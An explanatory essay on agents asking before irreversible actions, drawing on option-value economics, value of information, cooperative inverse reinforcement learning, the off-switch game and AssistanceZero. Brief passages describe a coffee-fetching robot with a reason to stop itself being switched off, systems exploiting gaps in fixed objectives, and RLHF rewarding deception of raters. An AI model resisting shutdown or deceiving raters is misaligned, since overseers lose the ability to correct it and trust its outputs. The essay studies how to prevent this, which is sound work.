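# Asking before acting: whether an AI system can question people first instead of undoing its mistakes later

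## What the ability to undo an action is worth

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, such as sending messages, editing files, placing orders and deleting data. Their instructions rarely cover everything the person cares about, so agents often have to act while unsure what the person wants. Many of the resulting mistakes do little harm because someone notices and reverses them. Others, such as permanently deleting a file or sending a payment to a stranger's account, are hard or impossible to reverse. Designers can restrict agents to actions that someone can undo. They can also have the agent reduce its uncertainty before acting, by asking the person, trying a reversible version of the action, or waiting until it knows more. Decision theory and AI research can help establish how much of the value of being able to undo an action these three methods recover. So can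 environmental economics, where much of the theory of irreversible choice began.

### Reversible actions and uncertain wishes

An action is reversible if someone can later cancel its effects with effort and expense that are small compared with the harm of leaving them. On this definition, reversibility is a matter of degree. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way. Yet many losses that look final are partly recoverable. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming, where a secondary forest may grow back and look much the same but have a different ecology. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe lakes that recover slowly after pollution stops, and whose trout may never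 return if another species has taken their place. Restoring a deleted file can also be only a partial recovery, since the complete file may come back an hour after the meeting it was needed for.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to free some storage, and the assistant finds an old archive. There is a 0.9 probability that the user does not want the archive, in which case deleting it is worth +10. There is a 0.1 probability that the user does want it, in which case permanently deleting it is worth −200. Keeping the archive is worth 0 in either case.

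| | Archive unwanted (0.9) | Archive wanted (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently | +10 | −200 | −11 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | +10 | 0 | +9 |

An assistant that can learn nothing more keeps the archive, because deleting it has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Keeping it is the wrong choice nine times in ten, but each time the assistant misses a gain of only 10.

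The figures 0.9 and 0.1 are the agent's probabilities for what the person wants, and they express its preference uncertainty. Classical decision theory puts probabilities on states of the world and takes the person's utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is to that person) as known. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) treats the utilities as random variables too. Their starting distribution comes from the recorded preferences of similar people, much as an assistant might estimate its 0.9 from what earlier users did with old archives.

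Chajewska and colleagues used prenatal diagnosis as their test case. The available tests detect chromosomal abnormalities but raise the risk of miscarriage. Clinicians had often applied one standard set of utilities to every patient, so they recommended testing for all women above 35. The researchers found that the best choice depended considerably on how each woman felt about the possible outcomes, especially a miscarriage or having a child with Down's syndrome. A policy that suits the average patient can therefore be wrong for many patients, and some of its consequences are permanent.

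The agent can reduce its uncertainty by sending the person a query, which is a request for an answer, an approval, a comparison between options or a demonstration. The term is deliberately broad. According to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002), the same mathematics can handle any interaction that gives even noisy information about the user's utilities.

### The value of information

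What is an answer worth before one has it? The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after the answer instead of before it, leaving out the cost of getting the answer:

VoI = E_y[max_a E(U | a, y)] − max_a E(U | a)

Here U is the person's utility, a is an action and y is the answer. In the last term, the agent picks the single action with the highest expected utility given what it knows now. In the term before it, the agent picks the best action for each possible answer before averaging over the answers, weighted by their probability.

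In the archive example, the agent's best action without further information is to keep the archive, which is worth 0. If it learns the truth first, it deletes the archive in nine cases out of ten and keeps it in the tenth, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The information is therefore worth 9. Boutilier assigns each query a penalty for the user's time and mental effort, and counts the query worthwhile if its expected value of information exceeds that penalty. Asking about the archive would be worthwhile at any penalty below 9, provided the answer is truthful.

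The figure depends on p, the probability that the user wants the archive. Deleting without asking breaks even at p = 1/21, a little under 5 per cent. Below that point, an agent that cannot ask will delete the archive, and knowing the user's wishes is worth 200p, the expected loss avoided. Above it, the agent will keep the archive, and knowing is worth 10(1 − p), the expected gain from deleting when it is safe. The value of information peaks at about 9.5 at the break-even point and falls to zero where the agent is already certain. It is never negative if asking has no drawbacks, because the agent can ignore the answer.

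### Where option value comes from

Economists faced the same problem in deciding what to do with wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development when the loss from destroying wilderness is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Both papers concern what is now usually called option value, the value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before having to make it.

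Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, sets out the mechanism with a tract of land and two periods. The planner knows the benefit of development in each period, D₁ and D₂, and the benefit of preservation in the first, P₁. The later benefit of preservation is uncertain. With probability π it will turn out lower than D₂, and with probability 1 − π it will take a high value, P₂ʰ, which exceeds D₂. Suppose that on average development looks better in the second period. A planner who expects to learn nothing will then develop at once whenever D₁ exceeds P₁. A planner who will know the truth before the second period should develop at once only if

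D₁ − P₁ > α(1 − π)(P₂ʰ − D₂)

where α discounts the future. The left side is what the planner gains by developing one period early. The right side is the expected loss in the cases where the planner would want the land back and could not have it. That extra hurdle exists only because of the prospect of learning.

The same inequality applies to the archive. If the system will learn tomorrow whether the user wants it, deleting today makes sense only if having the space a day earlier is worth more than 0.1 × 200 = 20. The rule matters more when blind action looks attractive. If the chance that the user wants the archive is 2 per cent instead of 10 per cent, blind deletion has an expected value of +5.8, enough to justify it under a conventional calculation. But waiting a day to find out has an expected value of 9.8 if the delay does no harm, so a positive expected value is not enough to justify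 an irreversible step.

Fisher and Hanemann show that the premium on flexible first steps exists for risk-neutral as well as risk-averse decision-makers. They express it as the value of later information if one has held back, minus its value if one has acted. With the original odds, these values are 9 and 0, because no information helps once the archive is gone. If someone could reverse the deletion instantly and for free, the information would be worth 9 either way and the premium would be zero. Fisher and Hanemann's analysis also covers learning how highly future generations will value an ecosystem, so the theory has for decades included uncertainty about what people want as well as uncertainty about nature.

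The value Arrow, Fisher and Henry described is often called quasi-option value, while the finance literature has a separate option value, associated with Dixit and Pindyck. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the two: quasi-option value is the value of learning given that one postpones, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain from postponing given that one will learn. For the archive as first described, both are 9. They differ when delay greatly reduces the benefit of acting. In the 2 per cent case, suppose the disk is nearly full, so that freeing space is worth 10 today but only 3 tomorrow. Waiting for the truth then yields 0.98 × 3 = 2.94, against 5.8 for deleting at once. Learning would still be worth 2.94 to an assistant that had waited, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero because deleting at once is better. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and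 Cyclical Investment*, applied the underlying rule to business investment, arguing that a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the information it would gain by waiting is worth.

### When there is nothing to gain

Keeping a choice open has no option value in this sense if nothing will be learned. Suppose the archive belonged to someone who has left the company and nobody knows what is in it. Tomorrow the probabilities will still be 0.9 and 0.1, blind deletion will still be worth −11, and the assistant will keep the archive for the same reason as today. The OECD chapter makes this a condition of the whole theory, with no gain from delay where ignorance cannot be resolved. Graham-Tomasi states more exactly that if one cannot find out that the earlier decision was wrong, the prospect of learning should not affect that decision, and the value of information is zero.

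Even when the assistant learns something new, the information is worth nothing if no possible result would change its choice. Suppose the assistant could check when someone last opened the archive, and the result would move the probability that the user wants it to either 7 per cent or 13 per cent. Both are above the break-even point, so the assistant would keep the archive either way, and by the formula the check is worth nothing. Asking the user is worth 9 because a "no" would lead the assistant to act differently.

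Holding back can also be irreversible. In the pollution problem that Fisher and Hanemann study, an authority that builds a treatment plant too early can resume polluting, but if it builds too late, the lake may never recover. The OECD chapter finds that climate policy is irreversible in both directions, because money spent on control measures can't be recovered and warming accumulates while governments wait. An assistant can face the same problem on a small scale. If a full disk stops tonight's backup, keeping the archive puts other files at risk, so the zero in the "keep" row is wrong.

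The result is most straightforward for all-or-nothing choices like the archive. When the decision-maker can act by degrees, the effect holds only under further conditions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that it holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, and that it fails for decision-makers who are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

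Option value is also not always the largest factor in a decision. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to price the benefits that forests bring to the rest of the world. Likewise, if the harm from losing the archive were 50 instead of 200, deleting it without checking would be worth +4, and learning the truth first would add only 5. An agent may therefore make a bigger mistake by misjudging the size of the harm than by ignoring option value.

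### Three views of what an agent should do

In Fisher and Hanemann's model, information arrives through the passage of time or a separate research programme, whatever the decision-maker does. An assistant usually has to seek it out, and views differ on how. On the "ask first" view, the agent should question the user before any step it cannot undo, because a short answer may secure most of the 9 and so provide much of the benefit of an undo button. Those who would keep actions reversible distrust this reliance on answers. They would have the assistant move the archive to a recoverable folder, and some would add an impact measure, which penalises actions that reduce what could still be achieved afterwards. On the "ask rarely" view, the agent should act on its best estimate and save its questions for cases like the archive, because an assistant that asks about every file saves its user little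 work, and a user who faces a stream of requests may stop reading them. The views differ over two assumptions behind the figure of 9, that the user's answer is true and that the assistant can recognise the archive as a case for asking.

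## The argument that asking first can replace undoing

The case for asking first starts from a claim about why undoing helps. A user who can restore a deleted archive benefits only on finding out that the deletion was a mistake. Had the assistant asked, the user might have pointed this out beforehand, and there would have been nothing to restore. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The ability to undo an action improves the outcome only if someone learns, after the action, that it was a mistake.
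2. A question can often bring the same information before the action.
3. An agent that has the information before it acts can choose correctly the first time.
4. So a question can secure most of what the ability to undo would be worth, even for an action that nobody can undo.

Economic theory supports the link between undoing and learning. According to *Information and the concept of option value*, the option value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole but cannot exceed it, at least when the choice is between full development and none. The same limit applies to the archive. Even if restoring it were instant and free, and the user noticed every mistake, undoing would be worth no more than the 9 gained by learning the truth first.

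The weaker step is the claim that asking first provides the same information, because some of that information may not exist yet. A user can truthfully answer in January that nobody needs the archive, then take on a project in March that depends on it. If the system deleted the archive after the January answer, the user now needs a restorable copy.

### What asking saves and what it costs

Suppose restoring the archive takes 5 units of time and attention, and asking a question takes 1. Suppose also that the user always notices a wrong deletion and answers the question truthfully.

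| | Archive unwanted (0.9) | Archive wanted (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, restore if wrong | +10 | −5 | 8.5 |
| Ask first | +9 | −1 | 8 |
| Keep without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking first is worth 8, compared with 8.5 for undoing. Asking doesn't require an undo button, so it is still worth 8 when deletion is permanent.

The general comparison depends on how often each method catches a mistake. Let s be the probability that a question reveals that the user wants the archive, given that they do. Let d be the probability that someone notices a wrong deletion while there is still time to reverse it. As before, p is the probability that the user wants the archive. Write G for the gain from deleting an unwanted archive, L for the loss from permanently deleting a wanted one, r for the cost of restoring it, h for the harm done while it is missing, and c for the cost of the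 question. If the user never objects to a deletion that they would in fact welcome, the expected values are:

Ask first: (1 − p)G − p(1 − s)L − c

Act, then undo: (1 − p)G − p(1 − d)L − pd(r + h)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of asking:

pd(r + h) + p(s − d)L − c

The part with r and h is what asking saves by making reversal unnecessary. The part with s − d compares how well the two methods catch mistakes, and it is negative when experience would reveal more than the question does. Asking the question also subtracts c from the total.

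In the table, s and d are both 1 and h is zero, so the advantage of asking is 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5. If the archive is missing during a meeting and this causes interim harm worth 15, the value of undoing falls to 7 and asking, still at 8, becomes the better choice.

The user must answer a question every time but needs a restoration only when the deletion was wrong. Asking is therefore better only if a question takes less effort than a reversal would, multiplied by the chance of needing one. If a question takes 1 unit of effort and a reversal takes 5, the chance of a mistake must exceed 20 per cent. If the right result is worth 5 units and the odds of a mistake are even, asking yields 4 and undoing yields an average of 2.5.

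Knowledge that comes only from experience can matter far more than these small losses. Suppose the archive feeds a monthly report that the user has forgotten about, and that such lapses account for a fifth of the cases in which the user wants the archive. Then s is 0.8. The assistant permanently deletes a wanted archive in 2 per cent of all cases, an average loss of 4, so asking yields 4 instead of 8. Undoing still yields 8.5, because the user notices when the report fails.

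### Undoing depends on information too

The figure of 8.5 assumes that someone notices every wrong deletion. If someone notices with probability d, and unnoticed deletions are permanent, undoing yields −11 + 19.5d. That beats keeping the archive only when d exceeds about 0.56. At d = 0.5, an assistant that relies on undoing does worse than one that never deletes anything, even though undoing works whenever someone tries it.

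People can fail to notice a mistake in time for ordinary reasons. A folder of recoverable files may empty itself after thirty days, while the user looks for old tax records only when an auditor asks for them three years later. Graham-Tomasi's point about undiscoverable errors applies here. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) builds the link between revising and learning into its definition of flexibility. In its model, someone makes a commitment, receives information, and then has a chance to revise. The commitment's flexibility value depends on what the information makes it possible to achieve by revising. Being able to revise a commitment adds no flexibility in this sense if revising leads to nothing better.

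Compared with a question that gets a truthful answer and lowers the payoff by 1, undoing does better only if people notice more than 97 per cent of mistakes. But asking is equally exposed to error. A question that catches a share s of the mistakes yields 20s − 12, so asking beats keeping the archive only when s exceeds 0.6. The choice between asking and undoing depends largely on whether a person is more likely to recognise a mistake in advance or to come across its effects later.

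An agent can also ask first and then delete in a way that can be reversed. How much this helps depends on whether the two methods miss the same mistakes. Suppose asking catches 80 per cent of mistakes and later use reveals 90 per cent. Asking alone yields 4 and undoing alone yields 6.55. If the misses are independent, the combination yields about 7.5. But an archive that a user forgets when asked may also be one that nobody notices is gone. If asking misses every mistake that later use fails to reveal, the combination yields only 5.95, less than undoing alone, because the value lost by asking exceeds the value saved by avoiding reversals.

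### When a question can stand in for an undo

For asking to replace undoing, five conditions must hold:

- The agent can put the question. It must recognise that there is something to ask, and someone with the authority to answer must be within reach.
- The person knows the answer. A new employee who inherited the archive may have no better idea than the assistant.
- The answer is true. A user who approves every request unread leaves the assistant where it began, with a blind deletion worth −11, and the question brings that down to −12.
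- The answer comes in time. If the disk fills at midnight and the user wakes at seven, the question can't save the backup.
- The question costs less than the reversals and interim harm it prevents, weighted by how likely they are. When the agent has no way to undo the action, the limit for the archive is again 9.

These conditions can fail in different ways. If the user never replies, the assistant can keep the archive and miss a gain of at most 10, but a careless yes could lead to a loss of 200. Silence usually does little harm as long as holding back is safe, and the agent knows it has learned nothing, whereas a false answer gives it no sign that anything is wrong.

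An undo button has a similar weakness, because an hour without complaints may mean that the deletion was right or that nobody has looked. An assistant that treats silence as approval will raise its estimate of d without evidence that people are noticing its mistakes.

### Are flexibility and information substitutes?

Economists have debated a more general version of the question, which is whether flexibility and information are substitutes or complements. They use flexibility to mean the range of later choices that a first step leaves open. The two are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable.

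Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, tied the value of flexibility to the amount of information an agent expects to receive. They called preserving flexibility a neglected aspect of behaviour under risk, important in decisions to hold liquid assets or to delay irreversible investment, and they based a simple model of the demand for money on it. Someone who holds cash can buy whichever asset looks best after the next piece of news, but that freedom has little use if no news is coming. On this account, flexibility and later information are complements, as they are in the archive, where a restorable copy and noticing a mistake are worth 8.5 together and neither is worth anything without the other.

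Information that arrives before the act is worth less when the act can be undone. If deletion is permanent, a truthful answer is worth 9, before subtracting the cost of asking. If the user always notices a mistake and can restore the archive at a cost of 5, the same answer is worth only 0.5. Asking first and being able to undo are therefore substitutes, even though being able to undo and learning from later experience are complements. Much of the apparent conflict comes from when the information arrives.

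An extra option does not always make information less valuable. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, shows that adding an option makes information at least as valuable, whatever the information and the starting belief, if and only if the amount the option adds to the decision-maker's best expected payoff is a convex function of their belief, meaning that its graph never bends downwards.

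His example is a doctor with a patient whose hand may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first the doctor can only put on a cast or do nothing. If surgery is added, it makes sense only when the doctor is confident that the bone is displaced, so it replaces just one of the existing choices, and information becomes at least as valuable as before. If stretching exercises are added instead, they are a middling treatment that replaces each existing choice in some cases. A small piece of information that would have switched the doctor from one existing choice to the other may then no longer affect the decision.

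Restorable deletion fails Whitmeyer's test too. An assistant with no undo button deletes only when the probability that the user wants the archive is below about 5 per cent. If restoring the archive lowers the payoff by 5 and every mistake is noticed, an assistant with an undo button deletes at any probability up to two thirds. When the probability is 10 per cent, the undo button makes a truthful answer far less valuable. But an undo button can also give an agent a reason to gather information it would otherwise ignore. Suppose the probability is 70 per cent and a check is equally likely to move it to 60 or 80. Without an undo button, the assistant keeps the archive either way, so the check is worthless. With one, the assistant deletes at 60 per cent, which makes the check worth 0.5.

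*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that information always becomes more valuable when the decision-maker is given a second, separate choice whose payoff adds to that of the first. For example, a user who answers "that project is over" may settle both what to do with the archive and whether to cancel a paid database. The answer's value is then the sum of its values for the two decisions, so an agent that counts only its value for the archive will ask too seldom.

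A related problem is how expecting better information should affect the amount of flexibility we keep. Salanié and Treich, in *Option Value and Flexibility*, prove that the effect is generically ambiguous, and they identify every type of model in which it is not. Those types include all the classical models, which helps to explain why the early results looked so uniform.

The debate was also about where information comes from. Arrow and Fisher assumed independent learning, in which information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (1984) considered what Fisher and Hanemann describe as dependent learning, in which information comes only from undertaking some development. Acting then has an informational benefit that may offset the option value of holding back. Fisher and Hanemann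 defended the original result in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1987). They argued that critics who found negative quasi-option values with independent learning had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They also found the positive sign of quasi-option value "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

Dependent learning is the hardest case for the argument that asking can replace undoing. If people will discover whether they need the archive only by trying to work without it, they can't tell the assistant in advance. The assistant can find out only by removing the archive as a trial that someone can reverse.

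### Refining one's values before choosing

In the archive example, the user knows what they want and only the assistant is unsure. But people are often unsure what they want. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under stated conditions, pausing to refine one's values before choosing has strictly positive expected utility. The theorem is a counterpart to I. J. Good's 1967 result that free evidence about the world cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility.

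In their model, a person starts with a coarse description of an act and then splits it into finer versions. For the archive, "keep it" might cover leaving it on the disk and moving it to an external drive. The user gives keeping the archive a value of 0 because that is the average over the versions. Suppose the user cannot yet tell which version is better, but a little thought will show that one is worth +4 and the other −4. The average is still 0, but a user who has distinguished the two versions can, after some thought, choose the better one and gain 4.

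The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is a reflection principle, which says that the person's present valuation of an act equals the average valuation they expect to have after thinking further, so they cannot expect reflection to make the act look better or worse. The second is that the person gives some probability to the finer versions differing in value, since telling the versions apart would gain nothing if they were certain to be equally good.

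The basic theorem also assumes that refinement has no cost. When each round has a fixed cost and successive rounds bring smaller gains, London and Mohseni show that the person should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least its cost. For example, if three rounds would bring gains of 4, 2 and 1, and each costs 1.5, the person should stop after two, with a net gain of 3.

This gives an agent a reason to ask questions that help users work out what they want, such as which parts of the archive they still use. The reason is strongest before a permanent deletion, which leaves no finer versions to choose among. But a question like "You don't need these old files, do you?" can undermine the reflection principle because its wording may push users predictably towards deletion. The theorem then no longer guarantees a gain. It also doesn't cover users whose preferences change through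 living without the archive. London and Mohseni set such changes aside and model people who specify more precisely what they already care about.

### Can information make irreversible failure more likely?

Good's theorem also has conditions. London and Mohseni note that its guarantee can fail when the agent's acts change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, or when other people respond to someone acquiring information. Kirk (2026) goes further in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, arguing that where failure is permanent, more precise information raises the probability of collapse over any finite period.

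Kirk studies games in which players cannot observe the true state of a system, such as a borrower's solvency, and act on noisy signals about it. His conclusion depends on three assumptions. First, a system that collapses never recovers and yields nothing afterward. Second, players switch abruptly to a dangerous action, such as withdrawing their money, when their belief crosses a threshold. Third, the criterion for success is survival, meaning that the probability of collapse must approach zero as the noise in the signals does. More precise signals spread beliefs more widely around the same average, so a group that starts just on the safe side of the threshold is more likely to cross it. Kirk concludes that players may do better to agree in advance on a noisier signal, which he distinguishes from lying.

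In the archive example, a check can seem harmful to someone who counts only irreversible losses but worthwhile to someone who weighs losses against gains. An assistant that learns nothing keeps the archive. Suppose a check lowers the probability that the user wants it from 10 per cent to 2 per cent one time in five, and raises it to 12 per cent otherwise. The assistant deletes the archive only at 2 per cent. The check therefore raises the chance of permanently deleting a wanted archive from zero to 0.4 per cent, but it also raises the expected value from 0 to 1.16.

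Kirk's general claim can fail for a group already on the dangerous side of the threshold, because more information gives the group some chance of crossing back and so can improve survival. The claim depends on survival being a concave function of belief near the threshold, so that spreading beliefs out lowers the average chance of survival. A function that drops sharply at a threshold has that property only for beliefs on the safe side.

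The worked example also contains an error. In it, two investors each withdraw if their signal falls below a cut-off, and a single withdrawal causes permanent default. When the borrower is sound, the signals gather around a value above the cut-off as the noise shrinks, so by Kirk's formula the probability of default tends to 0, not 1, as the preprint states.

Kirk extends the argument to a single decision-maker, a colonial power choosing how much to extract from a colony at risk of revolt. In this case the argument conflicts with Good's theorem, because a decision-maker who maximises expected payoff can ignore the signal, so receiving it cannot lower that payoff. The same holds for an assistant that asks its user a private question at no cost.

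The danger is more plausible when asking informs someone else. If an assistant asks a supplier whether an open order could be reinstated after being cancelled, the question may prompt the supplier to sell the goods elsewhere before replying.

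## The case for asking: agents built to be unsure what people want

A rule to ask before every permanent deletion would make an assistant ask about the archive, but it wouldn't cover other kinds of irreversible steps that the programmer hadn't foreseen. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed building the reason for asking into the agent's goal instead. The agent's only aim is to bring about what the person wants, and it starts out unsure what that is. Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that the usual approach of giving a system a fixed objective will become more harmful as systems improve, because they will get better at exploiting any gap between the objective and what their designers meant.

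### A game with one hidden goal

The Berkeley group models the situation as an assistance game, in which a person and an agent share one goal that only the person knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the formal version, known as CIRL. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out people's goals by watching them, on the assumption that they pursue those goals well and take no notice of the observer. CIRL makes the observer a second player. A game between a human H and a robot R consists of:

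- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and another for the robot, Aᴿ;
- the probability T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible values of a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants and which only the human sees;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which is the same for both players;
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ), which both players know;
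- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. Both try to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it fetches coffee for that person, not for itself.

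In the archive example, θ is either "wanted" or "unwanted". The assistant can delete, keep or ask, and the user can reply. Asking changes nothing on the disk, but it changes the assistant's probabilities, which determine how well it can choose next. If c is the cost of the question, y the answer, b_y the assistant's belief after hearing it, and V(b) the value of the best choice under belief b, then (with no discounting) asking is worth

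Q(ask) = −c + Σ_y P(y) V(b_y)

With a truthful user and a penalty of 1 for asking, this gives the same 8 as before, more than either keeping or deleting the archive is worth. The assistant asks because asking scores highest in the calculation it applies to every action. By that calculation, with the penalty still at 1, it will delete the archive without asking when the probability that the user wants it is below 0.5 per cent, and keep it without asking when the probability is above 90 per cent.

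The same calculation gives the user a reason to answer truthfully. A user who wants to keep the archive loses 200 by approving the deletion, so they will say no if they are maximising the shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is an explicit objective.

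They also proved that CIRL can be reduced to a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which a single decision-maker keeps probabilities over the part of the state it cannot see. Finding the best joint plan for two players with private information is in general extremely hard, because each must reason about everything the other may have seen. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, so the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ. POMDPs are still difficult to solve, and choosing among many possible questions adds to the difficulty.

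### Why people should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the human's role with an example about office supplies. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below a half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, she gets 1, but the robot infers that the two items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own turn is worth 0.02 less, but the total rises from 46.92 to 51. In the best joint plan, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly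 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The researchers then tested the idea in a simulated navigation task. During the first half of each run, a simulated human steered the robot around a grid. The robot inferred which areas were valuable, then navigated alone from a random starting point. One version of the human went straight for the highest reward, as an expert would. The other chose a path that would teach the robot more, for instance by visiting both valuable areas instead of stopping at the better one. Over 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the teaching version did better on every measure, including regret, meaning the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true preferences. Because the teacher was an algorithm designed to teach, the result shows what teaching can achieve but not how well people do it.

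An agent that watches someone who isn't trying to teach it can remain uncertain about what that person wants, however rational they are. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a version of this for the case where every action that is best under one goal is also best under another. Suppose a user who needs the archive always leaves it on the desktop, while a user who doesn't need it is equally likely to leave it there or move it. Finding it on the desktop raises the probability that the user needs it from 10 per cent to only about 18 per cent. But if users know that the assistant draws conclusions from the desktop, those who don't need the archive have a reason to move it, and leaving it there becomes a clear signal that the user needs it.

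### The off-switch game

An agent that asks must also accept the answer "stop". In Russell's example of why this might fail, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this problem with a robot that has three options. It can act at once, which is worth an unknown amount U to the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

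A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The expected values are therefore:

- Act: E[U]
- Stop: 0
- Defer: E[max(U, 0)]

Deferring can't be worse than either alternative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0. The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the difference between deferring and the better of the other two:

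Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This equals the expected gain from the cases where the action is good or the expected loss from the cases where it is bad, whichever is smaller. It is greater than zero whenever the robot gives some probability to both kinds of case.

For the archive, acting is worth −11, stopping 0 and deferring 9. The incentive to defer is 9, equal to the value of information. The two formulas are the same because the assistant learns from the user's choice whether U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same parallel.

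The argument matters most when the agent expects the action to be good. In the earlier archive case, an assistant that is 98 per cent confident the user doesn't want the archive still gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone.

Two features of the model are essential. First, the agent must treat the person's choice as evidence about what they want. If it treated the off switch as a random event, like a power cut, deferring would be a gamble between U and 0 and would never beat the better of the two. Second, the agent must be uncertain about its reward and able to learn more about it. An agent that can learn nothing more can average over the possible rewards and act as though the average were the truth, which is why much of AI research could ignore uncertainty about goals. Once a person can intervene, averaging discards information the agent could use.

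The person must also choose well enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### One policy for learning and acting

Many systems learn what people want in one stage and act on it in another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots, people rate responses, a model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well on that model. Shah and colleagues (2020) compared this two-stage approach, called reward learning, with assistance games, in which a single policy both learns what people want and acts on it. They argued that the single policy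 leads to useful behaviour that reward learning rules out, because the agent can plan its actions around what it expects to learn later.

The storage task shows one such gain. Suppose clearing duplicate files, which nobody minds losing, has a 60 per cent chance of freeing enough space, in which case deleting the archive would bring no further benefit. An assistant that must learn everything before acting loses 1 by asking the question every time, so the archive decision is worth 0.4 × 9 − 1 = 2.6. An assistant that can act before it has finished learning clears the duplicates first and asks only if the disk is still too full, so the decision is worth 0.4 × (9 − 1) = 3.2. It can also keep clearing duplicates while it waits for the reply and learn from what the user does in the meantime.

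Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, make a related criticism of RLHF. It rewards single responses that raters like, which discourages a chatbot from asking clarifying questions, and it can reward deception because raters can be fooled. In an assistance game, the agent's score depends on what the person really wants, so the agent gains nothing from a misleading answer that pleases the person.

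Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, usually with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of the computer game Minecraft. A human player and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the human can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

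PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns by trial and error, largely failed at this task. An untrained assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places blocks wrongly, so the clearest early lesson is that building loses points, and the assistant learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the rewards and the human's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to simulate possible continuations before each move. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that were not in the training data:

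| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The simulated human completed more of the house with 21 per cent fewer actions. In a further study, real players also took significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help. They rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human, and considerably more helpful than an assistant that had learned mainly by imitation.

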